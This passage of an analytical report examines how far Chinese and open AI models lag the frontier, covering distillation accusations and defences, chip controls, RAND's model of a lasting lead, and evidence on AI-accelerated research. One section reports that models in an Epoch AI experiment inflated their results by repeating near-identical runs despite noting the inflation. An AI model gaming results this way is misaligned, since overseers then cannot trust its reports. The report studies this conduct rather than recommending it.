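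The starting date explains some of the disagreement. In yaroslavvb's series, the longest lag is for DeepSeek's V3, from late December 2024. DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks later, and the 17-benchmark comparison treats that release as the point when the gap was smallest. The gap therefore appears to shrink if the count starts in December 2024 but to grow if it starts in January 2025. The V3 figure is also uncertain, because it comes from testing a 2024 model on benchmarks that Artificial Analysis chose for 2026 models. Cloutier and colleagues argue that using one fixed set of tests for every period is misleading for this reason.

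The increase in Epoch AI's estimate of the gap, from three months to four, is also weak evidence of a trend. One estimate is an average over almost three years and the other is an average over five months, and the earlier score gap of 7 points is within the later estimate's error range. The decrease AISI found is more convincing, because AISI ran similar tests both times and the change is larger. But those tests covered only hacking, and AISI expects that its method slightly underestimated the open models.

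Overall, the lag has risen and fallen since 2024 without a lasting trend. This fits the view that followers stay a few months behind better than the view that the lead is disappearing or growing. If the lead were disappearing, the lag on private tests and long tasks should be close to zero by now, but it is longer there than on other measures. If more compute were producing a growing lead, the lag should have clearly lengthened as American labs bought far more chips than Chinese labs, but so far it hasn't.

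The score gap on the Intelligence Index grew from 12 points to 18 within about a month in late 2026, on essentially the same tests. The Progress Index suggests that the frontier had sped up. K3.1 Pro's 31-point gap built up over 93 days, or about 10 points a month, while Ergo's 45-point gap built up over 177 days, or a little under 8 points a month. These rates are rough because the frontier advances in jumps, but a faster frontier would widen the score gap even if followers kept to the same schedule.

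One strong release doesn't establish a trend, and according to a caption in Mozilla's report, "the gap resets every release cycle". Fable 5.2, released no later than November 2026, will be a good test of whether the gap is growing. If an open model matches it by about May 2027, the lag will still be around six months. If none has matched it by the end of 2027, the lag will have passed 12 months, as Anthropic predicts for a world with tighter controls.

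## How far followers depend on the leaders' models and chips

Followers have stayed within months of the frontier, but many trained on the leaders' outputs and used American chips that the US government meant to keep from them. If that help explains why the lag is short, the lag is poor evidence of how close followers could stay without it. In the autumn of 2026, the leading labs and the US government cut back both kinds of help within weeks of each other, so followers' progress in 2027 should give some idea of how much the help mattered.

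### How a model learns from a stronger one

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's responses. The developer collects the teacher's responses to many questions and tasks, throws out the bad ones, and trains the student to predict the rest token by token, as with any other text.

A developer that trains on another model's responses pays for each response once and can reuse it as often as it likes. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this is why the method appeals to labs short of compute, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which draws on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two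 languages, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

The teacher's reasoning is more useful than its answers, because a student can reuse the steps on other problems. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, analysed over 60 Chinese military papers on distillation and thinks their main aim is to capture this reasoning, according to Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026). Some of these projects didn't need a strong teacher. One military unit used GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. Restricting the newest models wouldn't stop narrow uses like this, but a lab that wants to stay near the frontier needs outputs from near-frontier models.

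### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

DeepSeek ran the best-known experiments in early 2025, using its reasoning model R1 as the teacher and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models as the students. Epoch AI compared their scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; AIME, a harder set; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
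|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept between 87% and 97% of the teacher's score on each test. The smallest kept 86% of the teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, and its GPQA score wasn't far above the 25% it would get by guessing. Anyone who looked only at MATH would think distillation had worked well at every size.

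The 32-billion-parameter student does almost as much calculation per token as its teacher, R1, which has far more parameters in total but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. All the students had also been pre-trained, so they already had general knowledge before they learned from R1. The experiments mostly show that a developer can add a stronger model's way of reasoning to a decent existing model with little extra training, since about 4 billion tokens of R1's output were enough.

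To express this gain in compute, Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same scores. The estimates were several times more for GPQA and hundreds of times or more for MATH. These differ too much for either to describe models in general, so Ho looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but its developers also made other improvements, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's small GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet human voters preferred the full model only about 56% of the time, though voters judging everyday answers may not notice what a model can't do on hard tasks. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a lab needs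 several-fold.

In the earlier worked example, effective compute grew 41-fold a year. At that rate, a threefold compute saving from distillation equals about three and a half months of progress, and a sixfold saving equals almost six. A lab that is four to six months behind with distillation might therefore be 8 to 12 months behind without it. The inputs are rough, but they show why it matters so much whether followers' progress depends on the leaders' models.

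### Why a student can stay close but not pass its teacher

Training by imitation rewards the student model for giving the teacher's answer, even when it is wrong, so it can't teach the student to do something the teacher can't. The follower also has to wait until the teacher is available, then collect its outputs and train on them. A follower that improved only in this way could stay a few months behind indefinitely, but it could never take the lead, and it would stall if the leader stopped releasing models. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

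A White House memo of April 2026 similarly claimed that models built by unauthorised distillation don't match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, and gave the hacking ability of Zhipu's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. Both can be right, because a developer can do more than copy one teacher model. It can keep only the teacher's answers that pass a check, combine several teachers, or train the student model further by other means. The student may then beat any one teacher at some tasks, but the extra ability comes from the follower's own checking and training.

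Most of that further training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. This doesn't inherently limit the model to its teacher's level, because the score depends on whether an attempt works, not on whether it resembles the teacher's. Ho expects followers to need their own reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task. Lambert thinks people who credit distillation with most of the Chinese labs' progress overlook how much modern training depends on simulated tasks that labs build or buy.

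Zhipu's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, is Lambert's best example. Zhipu kept the same base model as GLM-5.2 and only extended the post-training, with more environments, more varied tasks and more compute. GLM-5.3 beat Kimi K3, which is about three times as large, on many benchmarks. *GLM-5.3*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, argued that nobody can simply distil environments, the systems for running them at scale, or the methods for combining them.

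Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Zhipu had Claude write training tasks, supply solutions, build tests and score the results, and that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its reinforcement learning environments. If so, even the training these followers did themselves relied partly on a leader's model. But this kind of help is easier to replace than a teacher model's reasoning, because a lab can use any good coding model for it, including its own.

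### The accusations against Chinese labs

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations in February 2026. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had carried out more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaking Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. The three companies mainly wanted Claude's abilities in coding, using software tools and working through long tasks. DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

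Other American labs have made similar claims. According to the law and policy site Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models, and Google described attempts to extract abilities from Gemini.

None of the three Chinese labs had responded publicly when the news site TechInformed covered Anthropic's accusations. In July, Moonshot denied a separate allegation by the Trump administration that it had built Kimi K3 through distillation, and credited its own changes to the model's design. In talks with the US Commerce Department that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment. Distillation is legal and common, and the leading labs use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.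 The Americans object to distillation without permission, since OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

In September, Anthropic published much larger numbers and named more companies.

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
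| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |

Some of the exchange counts reported in February are large enough to matter, but others probably aren't. Ho reckons that MiniMax could have gathered 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, about 25 times as much text as DeepSeek needed to pass on R1's reasoning to other models. At the same length per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have yielded little more than 1 billion tokens, which might improve a few skills but can't account for a near-frontier model. The 12 million exchanges in two weeks of July could have had a much larger effect, since they nearly match MiniMax's total.

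The September totals don't measure training data directly, though. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Anthropic also says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers, in Moonshot's case almost 300,000 times in ten days. Customers impressed by Kimi may sometimes have been judging Claude. Tests on downloaded weights avoid this problem, since the tester knows which model is answering.

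All these figures come from Anthropic, an interested party. But its account is detailed and its rivals have made similar complaints, so large-scale distillation is very likely happening. Sources disagree about how much it has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

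Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, agrees with them and offers another explanation for the short lag. Zhipu probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, which gives the Chinese labs time to keep improving. If a leader waits three months before releasing a model and the follower doesn't wait, a public lag of four months means a real lag of seven. The newsletter calls this probably the largest single reason that Chinese labs stay at the frontier. A follower gains that time whether or not it distils the leaders' models.

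### Defences against distillation

Anthropic's February measures focused mostly on detection: software that spots suspicious patterns of use, stricter checks on some kinds of account, and sharing evidence with other labs and cloud companies. Later measures protect Claude's reasoning directly. Developers now see a summary, while the full version stays encrypted. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further change that ties the encrypted reasoning to the conversation that produced it. This change applied first to new accounts and covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

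In October, Anthropic announced that distillers were extracting 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic also said it had turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic to defend against distillation, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

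A 90% drop from Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still leave 15 million, about as many as Anthropic attributed to all three labs together in February. A 99% drop would leave 1.5 million. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, and anyone who can use Claude still sees its final answers.

People familiar with Zhipu and Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed both companies, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has reportedly switched to distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If that works, Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences will set Moonshot back only by the difference between their models and the best one it can still use. That difference might be a few months, so defences at one or two labs would lengthen the lag a little but wouldn't stop distillation.

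Anthropic's protections against cyber misuse also hindered copying. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, but these protections spoiled the results, so it switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy its restricted models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Withholding a model is the surest defence, but the lab gives up most of the revenue the model could earn.

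### Smuggled chips and rented data centres

Followers also get help from American hardware. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up a third of China's AI compute. Any estimate of smuggling is uncertain, but court cases suggest that the trade is large. According to Anthropic, US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Anthropic also cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model, as of May 2026, on American chips banned from sale to China.

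Chinese companies could also use the best chips without importing them. Until November 2026, US law controlled the sale of advanced chips but not remote access to them, so a Chinese lab could legally rent a data centre in Malaysia full of chips it wasn't allowed to buy. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models in South-East Asia this way. Anthropic is an interested party here too, but a person who knows Moonshot's operations similarly told Reuters that the company rents the compute it trains on and prefers foreign providers.

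Chinese labs did not build their recent models on Chinese chips alone, so their short lag behind the leaders isn't evidence that they could have. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, which government officials had encouraged it to use, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025).

### The rules of November 2026

The US rule on rented computing power took effect on November 19, 2026. Companies already renting out more than its limit, equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies. Nvidia has told its manufacturers to stop sending servers to the four Asian countries, The Business Times reports, citing the Financial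 Times. Tom's Hardware reports that Bloomberg found spare capacity at data centres in the region. This suggests that Chinese customers had been renting much of it.

A lab can still do useful research below the limit, since about half of the innovations Barnett studied could have been developed on eight H100s. Training a flagship model takes far more chips, so the rule should affect model releases before it affects research.

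Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay so far, and that the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Tom's Hardware attributes the existing delay to a lack of chips, but it cites the more specific Reuters report. Zhipu has since released GLM-5.4, which is a quarter of GLM-5.5's planned size. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

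Moonshot is more exposed to losing foreign compute. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 that July. If it loses all its foreign compute, it expects the gap between major models to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more, so Kimi K4 might arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, is looking for compute in Europe, and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

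DeepSeek is already moving to Huawei's Ascend chips and rewriting its software, which it had built on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT has half the memory of Nvidia's Rubin R200, moves data about a fifth as fast and does at most a seventeenth as many calculations per second. DeepSeek would need many more Huawei chips for the same job, and Huawei can't make many. If DeepSeek still produces a near-frontier model on them, that would be the best evidence yet that a follower can keep up without American hardware.

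### What the three positions predict for 2027

The events of autumn 2026 are a natural experiment, because they changed a condition that researchers wanted to vary but did not control. If followers relied heavily on outside help, their lag should now grow. Whether it keeps growing also matters.

If a follower loses a fixed share of its compute, its lag lengthens once. A study that Anthropic cites estimates that tighter restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, up from about seven times now. In the worked example, that change adds only a month and a half to the lag. Slower growth in compute matters much more, because the lag keeps growing for as long as the follower's compute stands still. Suppose a follower starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and gets no more, while the leader's stock grows 4.1-fold a year and both labs keep benefiting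 from better methods. The follower starts 7.4 months behind, and is 12 months behind after a year and almost 17 after two.

People who think the lead will last expect something like this second case, because they doubt that China can make enough chips of its own. Those who think followers will stay a few months behind should expect the lag to rise as followers lose some of their help and then level off, but they disagree about how far it would rise. Ho's estimate of what distillation saves implies a rise of several months, while Lambert's doubts about distillation imply a smaller one. If the lead is shrinking, any increase in the lag should be brief.

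| Position | Lag at the end of 2027, if the restrictions hold | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Compute brings a durable lead | About 12 months | Keeps growing |
| Followers stay months behind, with much help from distillation | 8–12 months | Levels off |
| Followers stay months behind, mostly through their own work | 4–7 months | Stays there |
| The lead shrinks | Shorter than today's 4–6 months | Keeps shrinking |

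These ranges are rough inferences from each position, not forecasts by its supporters. They start from the lag of four to six months that Epoch AI reports, so anyone using a private test that shows a longer lag would need to start from a higher figure. The argument that cheaper models are good enough implies that customers will keep moving to open models even if the lag grows, but it implies nothing about how the lag will change.

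A lag of five months at the end of 2027, after a year of strict enforcement, would be strong evidence that followers can keep up without much help, and would count heavily against the view that the lead is durable. A lag of 11 months would be much harder to interpret, because it fits both a lead that keeps growing and one that is about to level off.

In Gan's model of a leader and a follower, a lag that will level off can look much like one that will keep growing. In the earlier example, the follower copied a tenth of the gap each month and stayed eight months behind. If the defences halve that rate to a twentieth, the lag will take years to settle at 16 months. After one year it will be just under 12 months and still rising. It would therefore take until 2028 or later to tell whether the lag is levelling off or will keep growing.

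### What could confuse the result

A short lag in spring 2027 would be weak evidence that followers can keep up without the leaders' models and chips, because models released early that year will have benefited a lot from the help available in 2026. Existing chip rental contracts can run until February, labs still have the data they have already collected, and chips already smuggled into China will keep working.

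Release schedules could distort the measurement in the other direction. If Moonshot releases a major model every 12 months instead of every six, the average age of its newest model rises from three months to six. This would add three months to its average lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as the last. The lag measured across all followers would grow by less, because other labs would release models in the meantime. If a Chinese lab stopped publishing its weights, the measured lag of open models would also grow. It would shrink if the leaders spent longer testing their models before release.

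The restrictions may not hold. The government could grant licences generously or enforce the rule badly, Moonshot may get its chips in Europe, and Google's and Meta's models may be good enough to distil from. In any of these cases, followers would still be getting help, so a short lag would not show that they could do without it. If Chinese labs run short of money, as Lambert expected, their models could fall behind for that reason, so a longer lag would not necessarily mean that they depended on the leaders' chips or models.

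The benefits of the leaders' models and chips will also be hard to separate, because follower labs lost access to both at about the same time and each affects the other. Distillation makes up for a shortage of compute, but a lab also needs compute to train on the outputs it collects, so Anthropic expects chip controls to weaken distillation as well.

Comparing labs and skills would help separate the effects of the chip rule from those of the defences against distillation. American open-weight developers can still buy chips, so if Chinese models fall further behind the frontier while American open models don't, the chip rule is the likelier cause. Moonshot, which rents chips abroad, should suffer more from the rule than a lab that trains on chips inside China. If the defences matter most, the lag should grow fastest in coding and in long tasks that use software tools, the abilities distillers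 targeted, even at labs with plenty of chips.

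## Whether AI-driven research could make a lead permanent

People have done most of the research behind AI models so far, so past lags mostly reflect competition between human teams. That could change through research feedback, the use of AI models to speed up the development of better ones. A lab with the best model could improve faster than its rivals, then use the improved model to go faster still. The capability gap could then widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same. In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI called research feedback a "wildcard". Ho thought its effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected it to grow within a few years.

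### When a lead feeds on itself

A bigger lead gives the leader better research tools, but it also gives the follower more to copy. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger:

yearly change in the gap = (feedback rate − catch-up rate) × gap

Suppose, using invented numbers, that catching up alone would close the gap at a rate of 0.5 a year. If the feedback rate is 0.3, the gap shrinks at a net rate of 0.2 a year and halves in about 3.5 years (0.69 ÷ 0.2). If the feedback rate is 0.7, the gap grows at a net rate of 0.2 a year and doubles in the same time.

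| Years from start | Gap with feedback of 0.3 | Gap with feedback of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 points | 20 points |
| 3.5 | 10 points | 40 points |
| 6.9 | 5 points | 80 points |
| 10.4 | 2.5 points | 160 points |

In both columns, AI speeds up research and the follower copies the leader. A fairly small difference in the feedback rate determines whether the lead disappears or keeps growing, so evidence that AI helps with research isn't enough to show that a lead will last.

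### RAND's model of a lasting lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), published in February by the American research organisation RAND, develops this reasoning much more fully. Tobias Sytsma, a RAND economist, compares two economies, a leader and a follower, in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any job a person can. The leader has a "decisive economic advantage" if its lead in income keeps growing and nothing the follower could realistically do would restore the balance.

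The model tracks four gaps between the two economies.

| Gap | What widens it | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology (how good each side's AI is) | Better AI speeds up research, and wide use teaches developers how to improve it | Ideas spread and the follower catches up |
| Deployment (how much work AI does) | Better AI is worth using for more jobs | Markets fill up, the follower imitates, or hardware runs short |
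| Hardware (chips, data centres and power) | The leader's higher income pays for more | The follower invests and supply spreads |
| Capital (other buildings and equipment) | Investment flows to the more productive economy | Equipment wears out |

These gaps determine the gap in income per person:

income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap)

Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so adding them multiplies the advantages. If the leader's technology makes workers twice as productive and its use of AI doubles its effective workforce, the combined advantage is fourfold. The leader would then have 2.6 times the follower's income with the same capital, and four times once investment had adjusted.

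### Four cases and a condition for stability

Sytsma divides the contest into four cases, according to whether hardware limits deployment and how quickly investment responds.

| | Plenty of hardware | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Investment responds fast | Technology and deployment decide whether the lead grows, and income follows at once | The lead grows if income buys new hardware quickly enough |
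| Investment responds slowly | The lead grows under the same conditions, but income follows later | Income, hardware, deployment and technology can still reinforce one another, with delays |

With plenty of hardware, the lead fades only if both of these are true:

T + D < 0

T × D > L × U

T, the rate at which the technology gap would grow on its own, equals feedback minus catch-up, as in the simple equation. D is the corresponding rate for the deployment gap. L is how much wider deployment improves the technology, and U is how much better technology increases deployment.

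Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year if left alone, so T × D is 0.04. If L and U are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead eventually grows at 0.1 a year, even though AI isn't speeding up its own research enough to outpace copying. Using AI more improves it, which makes it worth using more, a loop Sytsma calls the "development flywheel."

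A hardware shortage slows the flywheel, but the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware. If the technology and hardware gaps would each shrink at 0.2 a year and L is 0.5, then by Sytsma's condition for this case, the lead grows once the leader invests about 6% of its national income a year in AI infrastructure. That would be an enormous effort, given that the world currently spends about 1% of its income, close to $1 trillion a year, on AI data centres.

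This is why Sytsma finds that runaway research feedback is sufficient but not necessary for a growing lead. If T is positive, the lead always grows within the ranges Sytsma considers, because D is always negative and T × D can't exceed L × U. But T already has catching up subtracted from it, so this result means only that the leader pulls away once feedback exceeds catch-up, and leaves open whether it ever will. More surprisingly, the leader can also pull away when feedback doesn't exceed catch-up.

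### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true rates, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each run followed the two economies for 20 years and gave the leader a head start of three, six, 12 or 24 months, which then faded. Investment was fast in half the runs and slow in the other half.

| Result after 20 years | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The lead was fading | 21% |
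| The lead was growing, but the income gap was less than a hundredfold | 28% |
| The leader had reached at least 100 times the follower's income | 51% |

The share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap ranged from 39%, with a three-month head start and slow investment, to 62%, with a two-year head start and fast investment. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded.

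Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had runaway research feedback. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the others, and the development flywheel drove the remaining two. According to Sytsma's own summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median run with research feedback took about 10 years to reach a hundredfold gap, and some took only three. The median run without it took about 14.5 years.

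These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. He spread the values of T evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so feedback was stronger than catch-up in about five runs out of eight. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 78% reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5% of the other 1,500 or so. The 51% therefore comes mostly from assuming that runaway feedback is more likely than not. Someone who thought it very unlikely could use the same model and expect a gap that large in about one case in 20.

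The top of that range is also a rough guess. Sytsma started from an estimate that AI software becomes twice as efficient every six months and assumed that automated research would make this progress four times as fast. Sytsma also assumed that half of this progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the leader's advantage survives copying. This gives about 0.5, or 0.2 if only a tenth survives copying. The calculation also converts a steady speed advantage into one that compounds. A lab that always improves four times as fast as its rival extends its lead by the same amount each year, whereas with a positive T the yearly gain grows as the lead grows.

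### Acting early

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader had five times its income. Under "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and its expansion of hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", it limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

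| Follower's response | With runaway research feedback | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

When research feedback drove the lead, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower began early, twice as often as when it began at a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This follows from the equations, because a self-reinforcing gap is easier to reverse while it is small. The conclusion holds best when research feedback drives the lead. Without that feedback, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points.

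In these tests, a follower tries to hold back a leader. American chip controls do the reverse, so the percentages don't measure how well those controls protect a lead.

### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI can completely replace human workers, does its work reliably, causes no disasters, and always stays under its owners' control. Sytsma also assumes that the two economies have no allies and hardly trade with each other. If AI can't completely replace workers, dominance is still possible, as Sytsma shows in an appendix, but the speed at which better AI turns into income changes.

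The rates also stay constant for 20 years. In reality, a follower might put more effort into copying as it fell further behind, because it would have more to gain. Sytsma acknowledges that, in some cases where the gap grows endlessly, this would make it very large but finite.

Sytsma also sets hardware's direct effect on research to zero, so hardware improves technology in the model only by allowing wider deployment. This omission matters more for AI labs, which need compute for experiments. The model therefore can't show whether a chip shortage would stop research feedback or make the leaders' chips more valuable.

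### Evidence that AI is speeding up research

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors, and gave this as a reason to slow down. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and fast progress impresses investors, so the claim needed an outside check.

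METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November, after its researchers had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They thought the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times. They were confident that training compute hadn't started growing faster, and guessed that AI's help accounted for around 80% of the speed-up.

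METR's estimate is very uncertain. METR measured progress on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the general improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

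Some of the speed-up began before AI could help much with research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, and attributed this to reasoning models. METR also thinks causes other than AI's help probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025.

Researchers' own productivity is harder to judge. In an informal poll, Anthropic staff with access to the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considers such polls very weak evidence. Anthropic's programmers were adding eight times as much code a day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR inferred from this that coding tools had at least doubled what each researcher achieves (Kwa, 2026). His estimate assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his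 colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

OpenAI reports a change in the same direction. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them. OpenAI concludes that people are still central to the work.

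### How AI does when it works alone

Models look much less impressive in tests of whole research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the published method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the two main models had seen the researchers' paper or could search the internet. Each got 3,000 chip-hours of computing, or about 16 days on an eight-chip server.

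OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, or 35% on a generous reading. But Sol's method slowed training and seems to have come from existing techniques. The technique that Anthropic's Fable 5 devised didn't improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky variation, although they wrote in their notes that this would inflate the scores. Researchers therefore had to check everything, which used up some of the time that automation is supposed to save.

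Two newer models had probably been trained on text about the human method but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Implementing a good idea was evidently hard too, even when the models didn't have to come up with it.

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) came to a similar conclusion in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with answers that a computer can check, and agents do much better on those.

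The Epoch AI experiment is biased against the models because it compared them with a method that had worked well enough to publish, while many human teams fail to improve on a strong starting point and never publish the attempt. It also covers only one method. But even in a fairer test, these models would probably fall well short of replacing a research team. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues write in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026) that they know of no publicly disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successor.

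These failures are consistent with METR's estimate. Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, so people still choose the questions and catch the mistakes. Used this way, AI can double the speed of research even if it can't do the whole job. Runaway feedback is less likely for now, because the supply of skilled people still limits how much AI help a lab can use. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

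### The models that labs keep to themselves

Some of the models that help with research are available only inside the lab. METR's investigators learned of three unreleased Anthropic models, which they call Models 2, 3 and 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. By the end of METR's visit, Anthropic had therefore had about three months to use Model 2, while outsiders could neither use it nor copy from it.

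The speed-up is also harder to see without these unreleased models. Anthropic had earlier estimated it at 1.7 times, and the estimate rose to 1.9 when METR added results from newer unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as a single jump in the spring of 2026, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. That reading no longer fits when the internal models are included.

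A private lead of a given length also means a larger gap in capability when progress is fast. If Anthropic now improves its models twice as quickly, it makes as much private progress in three months as it used to make in six. A follower that matches the best public model could be much further behind in capability than it looks, even if it is only a few months further behind in time.

Outsiders learn about such models late, if at all. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also said Anthropic's public August report understated how much progress was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

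But a leader that relies on revenue from its models to buy more chips can't hold back its best models for long without weakening its other main advantage, having more chips than its rivals.

### Whether experiments hold research back

The most common objection to runaway feedback is that research requires experiments as well as ideas, and experiments require compute. A lab that gained a million AI researchers but no more chips would soon have more ideas than it could test.

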